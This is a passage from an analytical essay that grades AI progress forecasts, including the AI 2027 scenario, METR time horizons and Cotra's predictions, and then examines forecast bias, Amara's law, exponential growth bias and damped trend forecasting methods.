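The scenario's accuracy also varied by measure. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and was still below 85% at the end of the year. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted.

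The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts points out that by the team's own estimate, this speedup was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% average mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Much of the shortfall came from overestimating the starting level. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the scenario's starting level.

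The grade for time horizons depended on which published curve the team compared with the data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, which made the forecast slightly too slow. But the graph the team originally shared contained an error, and against its curve the pace was only 0.66, which made the forecast much too fast. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for what readers saw in April 2025. The 1.04 is more useful for judging the model's assumptions, though the team chose that comparison after the data had come in. A blogger who writes as titotal criticised the model at length in June 2025. AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticism.

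With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may have come from leaving out older predictions in the August grading. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, such as SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the worst misses.

The RAND Corporation's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommends that independent institutions test influential models against outcomes. The *AI 2027* team has published its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet so others can check them, but the team itself chose the measures, weights and curves.

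### Later, then earlier: the revisions

The team kept revising its forecasts as well as grading the old ones. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. The table gives forecasts for what the team calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the team specified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible.

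| Forecaster | Median at the start of 2026 | Median in April | Median in August | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

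Of Kokotajlo's two changes, the faster doubling rate shortened the forecast about three times as much as the lower requirement did, by a rough calculation. The best 80% horizon that spring was about 1.5 hours, and three working years are about 6,000 hours, or 12 doublings away. Those doublings take 66 months at 5.5 months each and 48 months at 4 months each, a difference of 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. The full model gives earlier dates because its doubling time shortens as AI improves.

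But the required horizon could be wrong by far more than a factor of three. The team itself doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Cotra suggests that the requirement might be surprisingly low, because people can usually divide a month-long software project into shorter pieces. If that always worked, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks it probably won't work completely, since dividing up a large project well is a long task too. Still, the difference between a requirement of 80 hours and one of 6,000 is more than six doublings, or about two years at 4 months per doubling.

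For this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

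This method makes the requirement easier to estimate, but the starting level is uncertain. Kokotajlo considered evidence ranging from a METR study, whose lowest figure was 1.04, to a survey of Anthropic's employees, who reported an average uplift of 4. With nothing else changed, the formula gives a date of spring 2030 for the first figure and September 2027 for the second. Both figures are poor measures of present uplift. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much it helps them.

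All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results first, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift figures. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views.

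### An outcome the model had put below 4%

Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, which was the most aggressive of the three.

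The result was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February the team had judged AI's contribution to research to be far behind the scenario, and in its December 2025 model it had reduced the speed-up it assumed for the years before full automation. If METR's estimate is right, the team had corrected this part of the forecast in the wrong direction.

That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would have contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

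The team looked for wrong parameter values and structural faults in the model, but reached no strong conclusions. One of its leading possible explanations is that AI coding is already close to the Automated Coder level. The team also infers that recent gains in general capability have each sped up research more than earlier gains did. If so, the model was wrong about how much capability gains speed up research, even if it was right about how fast capability was growing.

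The team now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. This means an AI so capable that a company would do better with it and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Simple extrapolations of recent trends give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when the team keeps only the simulated futures that contain a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. That median deserves little weight, because it comes from the small minority of simulations that matched a result the model had mostly missed. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

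METR had found that larger training runs explained little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks computing power for experiments was a likely cause. If so, AI itself contributed less than 80% of the acceleration, and the team may be replacing a model that was less wrong than it seems. Tadepalli also argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Someone who expects progress outside AI research to depend on data that is slow to collect has no reason to change their mind about superintelligence.

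Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that *AI 2027* was much too fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that the scenario's 80% time horizons are 111 times those for real work at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or more than two years at 4 months per doubling. Part of the gap must come from the tasks, because everyday research is messier than a benchmark, and a constant gap of that kind would not make the predicted rate wrong. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario's between June and October 2026, which would mean that the scenario got the rate wrong too.

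### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was also based on a level and a rate. The trend since 2019 would have given a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. The higher figure implies a doubling time of about 5 months.

In March, Cotra judged this forecast too low and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would require a doubling about every 3.3 months. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and found it more persuasive that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, although it solved only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

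Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours in November, which fits Cotra's January forecast better. At their doubling time, the horizon would reach about 35 hours after another six weeks, which is within the range of that forecast and far below 100 hours.

However, METR's new task set includes more open-ended tasks as well as much longer ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the open-ended tasks are harder for AI than older tasks of the same length, a model that scores 27 hours on the new set could have scored well above that on the old one. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like the old ones, so the November figures do not refute it. Cotra also warned that METR might struggle to make enough of those tasks to measure such long horizons.

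Cotra's revenue forecast does not depend on a choice of tasks, and it looks too low. In January, Cotra predicted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $110 billion in annualised revenue in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July. Cotra's guess of $17 billion for 2025 revenue was also little more than half the actual figure, while the guesses for almost every benchmark were too high.

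## Are errors about the rate of AI progress biased in one direction?

The full record of AI forecasts doesn't support speeding up every new one, even though forecasts since 2021 have often been too slow. Forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, but they have overestimated several other things. Many of the underestimates also share a single cause, which makes them weaker evidence of a general bias.

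Being wrong in the same direction several times does not make a forecaster biased. Errors are biased if someone could have predicted their direction at the time of the forecast. Let the error be

e = ln(actual level) − ln(forecast level),

which is positive when the forecast was too slow. An unbiased forecaster's e averages zero, given everything that people knew at the time. One way to check is to find the factor that would have corrected a forecaster's old errors and apply it to new forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. If the new forecasts become more accurate, the old errors were a bias. If they don't, the old errors probably came from bad luck or from an event that did not repeat.

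### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. For each task, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compared these estimates with what AI had done about five and a half years later. It counted 10 tasks as done, while the researchers had expected about 9. Because some of the tasks are hard to judge, it gave a range of 7 to 15 for the number done.

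Levermore graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. He then recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task to take more time, or every task to take less.

| Change to every predicted wait | Brier score |
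| --- | --- |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times shorter or longer | 0.26 to 0.27 |

If the researchers had generally underestimated the rate of progress, shortening every predicted wait should have improved the score, but it made the score slightly worse. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

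But the comparison depends on very few tasks. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had named. A task given an even chance of being done within five years therefore counted as 50%, but as only 10% when he stretched the wait to six years. Only four tasks in Asterisk's list of the same forecasts have dates that stretching the wait by a factor of 1.2 would affect in this way. Asterisk graded the forecasts itself and found no bias in either direction, with six tasks early and six late.

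When the organisers repeated the survey in 2022, the researchers did much worse. By 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks earlier than they predicted. No task could yet be late, because the earliest date they had predicted was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that the researchers had given them less than a 10% chance, and 32 well-calibrated forecasts should have produced about three such surprises at most. The 2022 forecasts were too slow partly because the researchers did not know that AI could already do some of the tasks. For example, they expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. Such mistakes are about the current level of AI capability rather than its rate of progress.

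### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. The analysis measured the percentile at which each outcome fell in Metaculus's forecast. The outcomes should be spread evenly from the 1st percentile to the 99th if the forecasts were unbiased, and should cluster towards the top if the forecasts underestimated the rate of progress.

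A statistical test found no bias across all the questions taken together. But forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and forecasts of computing power and the number of research papers were too high. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, by an amount that could be chance.

The overall result therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a tournament with more benchmark questions would have shown that forecasters underestimated progress. The overestimates also have less to do with AI than the underestimates do. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months depends on conference deadlines. The tournament is decent evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks before 2023, but weak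 evidence that they overestimated anything important.

### How many misses can be one miss

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, because the same new models raise all of them. Suppose someone collects n forecast errors that all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

whereas independent errors would give σ²/n. The collection is therefore worth only

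n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent errors. Thirty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. If thirty independent and unbiased forecasts all turned out too slow, it would be a coincidence of about one in a billion. If all thirty depended on the same surprise, it would be one in two.

Even with many forecasters, errors can lean in one direction if they all face the same unknown. Many of the slow forecasts that Todd collected depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so everyone who had expected otherwise was wrong on every measure.

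One company's troubles can also look like a change in the overall pace of AI progress. OpenAI's models suddenly began to predict text better around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) attributes this mainly to a backlog. gw argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then arrived at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, forecasters who did not know about the backlog missed one event, even if it affected many benchmarks.

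In mid-2025, by contrast, AI progress was slower than some had thought it might be. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps with a time horizon of 8 hours by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). OpenAI's new GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025). Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 but much too slowly to reach 8 hours by August.

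A rough count of separate surprises since 2021 might include the jump in language models in 2022, the acceleration of 2024, the disappointment of mid-2025 and the fast progress of 2026. Forecasters underestimated progress in three of the four. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least three of four would be underestimates almost a third of the time.

### Why good forecasts look too cautious

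In the 1950s the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil found that economic forecasts usually understated the size of changes. This sounds like a fault, but good forecasts have to behave this way. If a forecaster uses all the available information, the remaining error is unrelated to the forecast, so the variances add:

variance of outcomes = variance of forecasts + variance of errors.

Unless the forecaster is never wrong, the forecasts must vary less than the outcomes.

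Suppose AI's score on some measure doubles in half of all years and grows eightfold in the others, and nobody can predict which will come next. The best forecast is fourfold growth, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. It will be off by a factor of two every year, too low in fast years and too high in slow ones. Someone who looks only at the fast years will conclude that the forecasts are always too low.

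A fair test of bias starts from the forecasts, for example by taking everything that people expected to double and measuring how much it grew on average. It is unfair to start from the largest changes and ask whether people predicted them, and the results that writers quote most often, such as the open problems in mathematics, are among the largest. AI Digest chose its list for 2025 in advance, and the benchmark forecasts on that list missed in both directions.

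Theil's finding can't account for an error that remains after averaging over a complete list. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament come closer to being a complete list, and forecasters predicted slower progress than occurred on all of them. But the four were so closely linked that they provide little more evidence than a single observation.

### Revisions that keep moving the same way

A forecaster who predicts 2032 today but expects to predict 2031 next year should predict 2031 now. In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a test. If a forecast is the average value of some fixed quantity given what the forecaster knows at the time, the expected value of the next revision must be zero, because the forecast should already include any change the forecaster can foresee. If revisions tend to follow the direction of earlier ones, the forecaster is ignoring information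 or absorbing it too slowly. Nordhaus found this pattern in many economic forecasts.

Repeatedly postponing the expected date of an event does not by itself show that a forecaster is biased. Suppose an event that has not happened yet always has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. The expected wait is always ten years, so each year without the event moves the expected date one year later. After five such years, the forecaster has made five revisions in the same direction without making a mistake. When the event does happen, the date moves earlier, but by then nobody is still forecasting it. Revisions in one direction are clearer evidence of bias when the forecast is for the probability that something happens by a fixed date, or for the level of something at a fixed date.

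The *AI 2027* team moved its dates later in December 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Anyone who expected more delays after the first change would have been wrong three times. The three moves towards earlier dates might mean that the team was absorbing news too slowly, but if each move had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have gone in the same direction a quarter of the time. The team was not alone in moving back and forth, as Greenblatt also revised his forecast in August 2025 after a lack of very fast progress.

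Cotra's record is more suggestive, as the "again" in the title *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* indicates. Cotra's forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 also suits the test, because the date is fixed. The forecast rose from 24 hours in January to over 100 in March. If Cotra had been adjusting too slowly, the next revision should have been upwards too. But the November figure from Kinniment and colleagues, up to 27 hours on a different set of tasks, gave no reason to go higher.

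Surveys of AI researchers show that revisions can also go the wrong way. Asterisk found that the median predicted date for the 32 tasks moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, shortly before AI achieved several of them earlier than predicted. The researchers seem to have partly repeated their earlier waiting times instead of keeping their earlier dates. For one task, they moved the date much earlier, but not by enough. They expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066 when surveyed in 2016, and in 2037 when surveyed in 2022, but AI had done so by September 2026. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so these changes partly reflect a different group of respondents rather than people changing their minds.

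### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks while overestimating its progress in what it does at work. In November 2026 Naam argued that extrapolations from benchmarks greatly exaggerate the tasks that AI can complete in practice. He converted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, into an 80% time horizon. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

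OpenAI's other data support such a short horizon. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's agents completed these shares of the research tasks that its staff gave them, without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, each doubling of task length divided the odds of success by about 1.6. Extending that slope to shorter tasks gives a 50% horizon of just over 2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes in Naam's comparison.

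The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, but METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours at the easier 50% standard. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, about 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If the same ratio holds for METR's newest result, its 80% horizon is about 5 hours, or 25 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133 times. That is still a gap of more than four and a half doublings. One objection Naam answers in an addendum is that the index might not be the ideal measure.

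Another possible explanation is that some of the tasks may be impossible. People sometimes ask for things that nobody could do with the data available, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose 15% of the tasks given to GPT-5 were impossible. To complete 80% of all tasks, it would have to complete 94% of the possible ones, which would raise its required odds of success from 4 to 16. On the usual curve, the tasks would have to be 5.5 times shorter, so the same model's 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5. Its 50% horizon would fall only to about 90 minutes. If more than 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap.

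But a constant share of impossible tasks would not explain the slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's 80% horizon. Progress looks faster on longer tasks. Agents did better in October on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than in March on tasks half as long, so the horizon at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Interpolating between the figures gives a doubling time of roughly three to five months, in line with METR's figure of 3.6 months. Agents may be improving quickly on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may instead have become better at choosing what to delegate.

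Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal work, and he considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as putting AI several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The two readings cover different companies and quantities, because METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and Naam compared the length of tasks AI can finish. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from making Naam's comparison for that company.

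Some of the gap is probably real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's system could carry out research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, but only "well-defined" ones. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Someone who predicts a benchmark horizon perfectly but assumes that an office can hand over any task of that length will be too optimistic about what AI can do there. The error is mainly in converting benchmark performance into workplace performance, so forecasting slower benchmark progress would not fix it.

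Handing tasks to AI does not guarantee faster progress either. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points to programming, where many teams now let AI write almost all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much users have benefited.

Still, forecasters have sometimes underestimated how much people would use AI. Todd reports that most members of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. AI companies' revenue, which depends on people using their products, has also exceeded most forecasts.

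### Amara's law

Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, is often credited with saying that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If this were always true, forecasters could correct for it by predicting smaller effects in the near term and larger ones in the long term. But the remark doesn't specify how long either period is, so its supporters can count any disappointment as short-run and any success as long-run. Testing it requires forecasts of the same quantity for both a near date and a distant one.

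The 2016 survey seems to fit Amara's remark. None of the tasks the researchers expected by 2023 came early, and all six early arrivals were tasks they had expected in 2026. But the forecasts were graded in 2023, when a task expected in 2026 could be early but not yet late, which explains part of the pattern. The theorem forecast is better evidence, since the researchers expected a wait of fifty years and it took ten. It was a forecast of what AI could do, though, and Amara's remark is about the effects of technology.

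Other cases contradict Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue when looking only a year ahead. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 1974 forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 was more than eleven times too high. When Farmer and Lafond extended past cost trends more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, the opposite of what the law predicts. People also tend to quote the law about technologies that eventually succeeded, such as the internet, and those are the ones whose long-run effects forecasters were most likely to have underestimated. Most long-run forecasts of AI's effects on employment and economic output are for dates that have not arrived, so only the short-run half of the law can be tested so far.

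## Why do people misjudge compounding growth?

People who extend a compounding series in their heads usually guess far too low. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*, and it could explain why some forecasts of AI progress were too slow. But the experiments behind it tested mostly students and members of the public, on topics other than AI.

### Underestimating the growth factor

In 1975 W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published an early experiment on the subject. Studies of this kind showed people five numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked how the series would continue. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), summarise the result in a formula. If the series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

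α × e^(βb),

where α is 1 or a little more and β is usually below 0.2. In the example b is 1, so the numbers grow about 2.7-fold per step. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people would continue them at 1.2-fold, which makes the doubling time five times too long. Five steps later the series reaches about 22,000, but the formula predicts an answer of about 400.

When people extrapolated one year at a time, they used the same multiplier at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers took this to mean that people apply the right rule with the wrong growth factor. This is hard to tell from a single answer, because adding the last increase, 93, five times would give about 610, which is just as far off.

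Wagenaar and Timmers then tested whether more data would help. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden the same curves as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. All three versions of a curve started and ended at the same values, so they implied the same growth rate. For the curve from 3 to 148, the correct answer was about 8,100. Their fitted equations give typical answers that fell as students saw more numbers, from about 780 with three to 440 with five and 320 with seven.

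Their explanation was that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when there are more numbers in between. The fitted β was close to zero in every group, so the students hardly responded to how steep a series was. Those who saw only three numbers simply multiplied the last one by a larger factor. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) presented growth as a falling series and found that people do better with shrinking numbers.

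The same error affects savings and debt. A deposit of $1,000 at 7% interest grows to about $15,000 in 40 years, but someone who counts only $70 in interest each year expects $3,800. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define the bias as a tendency to "linearize exponential functions" when judging them intuitively. They found that households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less, even after controlling for many other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it suggests that people also make the error outside puzzles with a 20-second limit.

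People also tend not to notice their errors. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer ran an experiment with payments for accuracy and found that participants strongly overestimated how accurate they were.

### Doubling times instead of growth rates

The pandemic prompted researchers to look for ways to help people judge exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran an online experiment in late March 2020 with 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. In the scenario, a country has 974 infections, and the number grows by 26% a day, which means it doubles every 3 days. Precautions would slow this to 9% a day, or a doubling every 8 days. Each student saw either growth rates or doubling times and, without a calculator, estimated either numbers of cases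 or lengths of time.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rates | Median answer, doubling times | Share underestimating, growth rates | Share underestimating, doubling times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases after 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
| Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% | 21% |
| Cases avoided by precautions | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |
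| Days gained by precautions | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% | 36% |

(In the second row, "underestimating" means underestimating the growth, and so naming too long a wait.)

The share of students who underestimated the spread was about 24 percentage points lower when they were given doubling times, and about 48 points lower when they were asked for a date instead of a number of cases. Doubling times helped less with judging the benefit of precautions. 87% of students underestimated it with doubling times and 94% without, a difference that could be chance. Asking for the time gained instead of the cases avoided still lowered that share by about 50 points.

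Doubling times may help partly because they make the arithmetic easier. If something doubles every 3 days, it doubles exactly ten times in 30 days, whereas hardly anyone can raise 1.26 to the 30th power in their head. Asking for dates also makes a given mistake look smaller, because errors in dates don't compound. But that effect can't explain why fewer students underestimated growth, because someone who assumed too slow a rate would count as underestimating it whether or not the question asked for dates.

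Warning people about the bias may not be enough. Over 80% of the students who estimated cases thought other people's answers would be too low, but most of them still gave low answers themselves. Explaining the error can still affect opinions. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found more support for distancing among people whose misperception they had corrected.

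### Flattening a plotted trend

People also misjudge trends that don't compound. When they extend a plotted line by eye, they usually draw it too flat, so their forecasts are too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. This error is called *trend damping*. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, asked 350 business students to forecast from graphs and found that they responded to trends differently from a standard statistical method. The usual explanation for damping was that people start from the last data point and don't move far enough from it.

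*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) showed that this explanation is incomplete. Participants saw graphs of 50 past sales figures and forecast the next eight. In the first experiment, with 662 people after exclusions, forecasts were mostly too low for curves that bent upwards. But when curves were levelling off, people drew the continuation too steeply, which could not happen if they always moved too little from the last point. In the second experiment, people continued steep straight lines too shallowly and shallow ones too steeply, even with bonuses for accuracy.

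People also made lower forecasts for the same line when the other graphs in the session were less steep, so the damping might have come from the mix of graphs. Harvey and Reimers tested this in a third experiment by showing each person only one graph. The damping persisted, although they excluded about a quarter of the participants for outlying answers.

They concluded that people pull their forecasts towards the growth they are used to seeing. An older study they discuss, by Gideon Keren, fits this conclusion. Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices from the same kind of rising series, and the Israelis, who had lived through higher inflation, flattened the trend much less.

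Damping may therefore be a sensible habit, even though it produces errors in laboratory experiments. An experimenter's formula can keep a series growing forever, but populations, tumours and sales of new products usually reach some limit and level off, so people who expect this will make better forecasts of them.

### A method that damps trends on purpose

Statisticians have built the same caution into a forecasting method. Everette Gardner worked on stock control for the US Navy in the 1980s, where forecasts of demand for spare parts were too high and led to excess stocks. With Ed McKenzie, he modified a standard method that tracks a series through its current level S and its current trend T, the change per period. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, update the two whenever a new observation X arrives:

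S(t) = a·X(t) + (1 − a)·[S(t−1) + φT(t−1)]

T(t) = c·[S(t) − S(t−1)] + (1 − c)·φT(t−1)

The weights a and c, between 0 and 1, set how much the newest data count. The forecast m periods ahead is

S(t) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × T(t).

The forecast continues the trend as a straight line if the damping parameter φ is 1, and is flat if φ is 0. For values in between, each period adds less than the one before, and the total future change approaches T × φ/(1 − φ).

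Take a quantity that has gone 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and apply the method to its base-2 logarithms. With a and c both set to 1, the level is the latest value, 5, and the trend is the latest change, 1. One year ahead, φ = 0.9 gives 5 + 0.9 = 5.9. Two years ahead it gives 5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 6.71. Converted back from logarithms, the forecasts are:

| Years ahead | φ = 1 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
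| 1 | 64 | 60 | 45 |
| 2 | 128 | 105 | 54 |
| 3 | 256 | 174 | 59 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 412 | 63 |
| Eventual ceiling | None | 16,384 | 64 |

If growth stops at 64, the undamped forecast for year 5 is 16 times too high and the damped forecast (φ = 0.9) is about 6 times too high. If the doubling continues, damping makes the forecast 2.5 times too low. If growth speeds up to fourfold a year, the quantity reaches 32,768, so the undamped forecast is 32 times too low and the damped one is 80 times too low. Damping would have improved the 1974 forecast of nuclear capacity, but modellers who assumed that the fall in solar costs would soon level off made their forecasts worse.

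In the M competitions, named after their organiser Spyros Makridakis, forecasters saw the early part of each data series and predicted the rest. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis and colleagues, 1982) describes the first competition, which compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series of sales, economic statistics and population figures. Methods that continued a straight trend typically overshot at long range. Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the same series. It gradually flattens, or damps, the trend, and its average error was 16.2%, compared with 18.1% for the undamped version. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the benefit probably came from avoiding a few very large overshoots.

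These averages combine yearly series with quarterly and monthly ones, and the difference matters for AI. In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitted method damped only about 20% of those and was no more accurate on them than a straight trend. It was more accurate than a straight trend on the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were erratic. A different method, which damped every series, made some extremely large errors.

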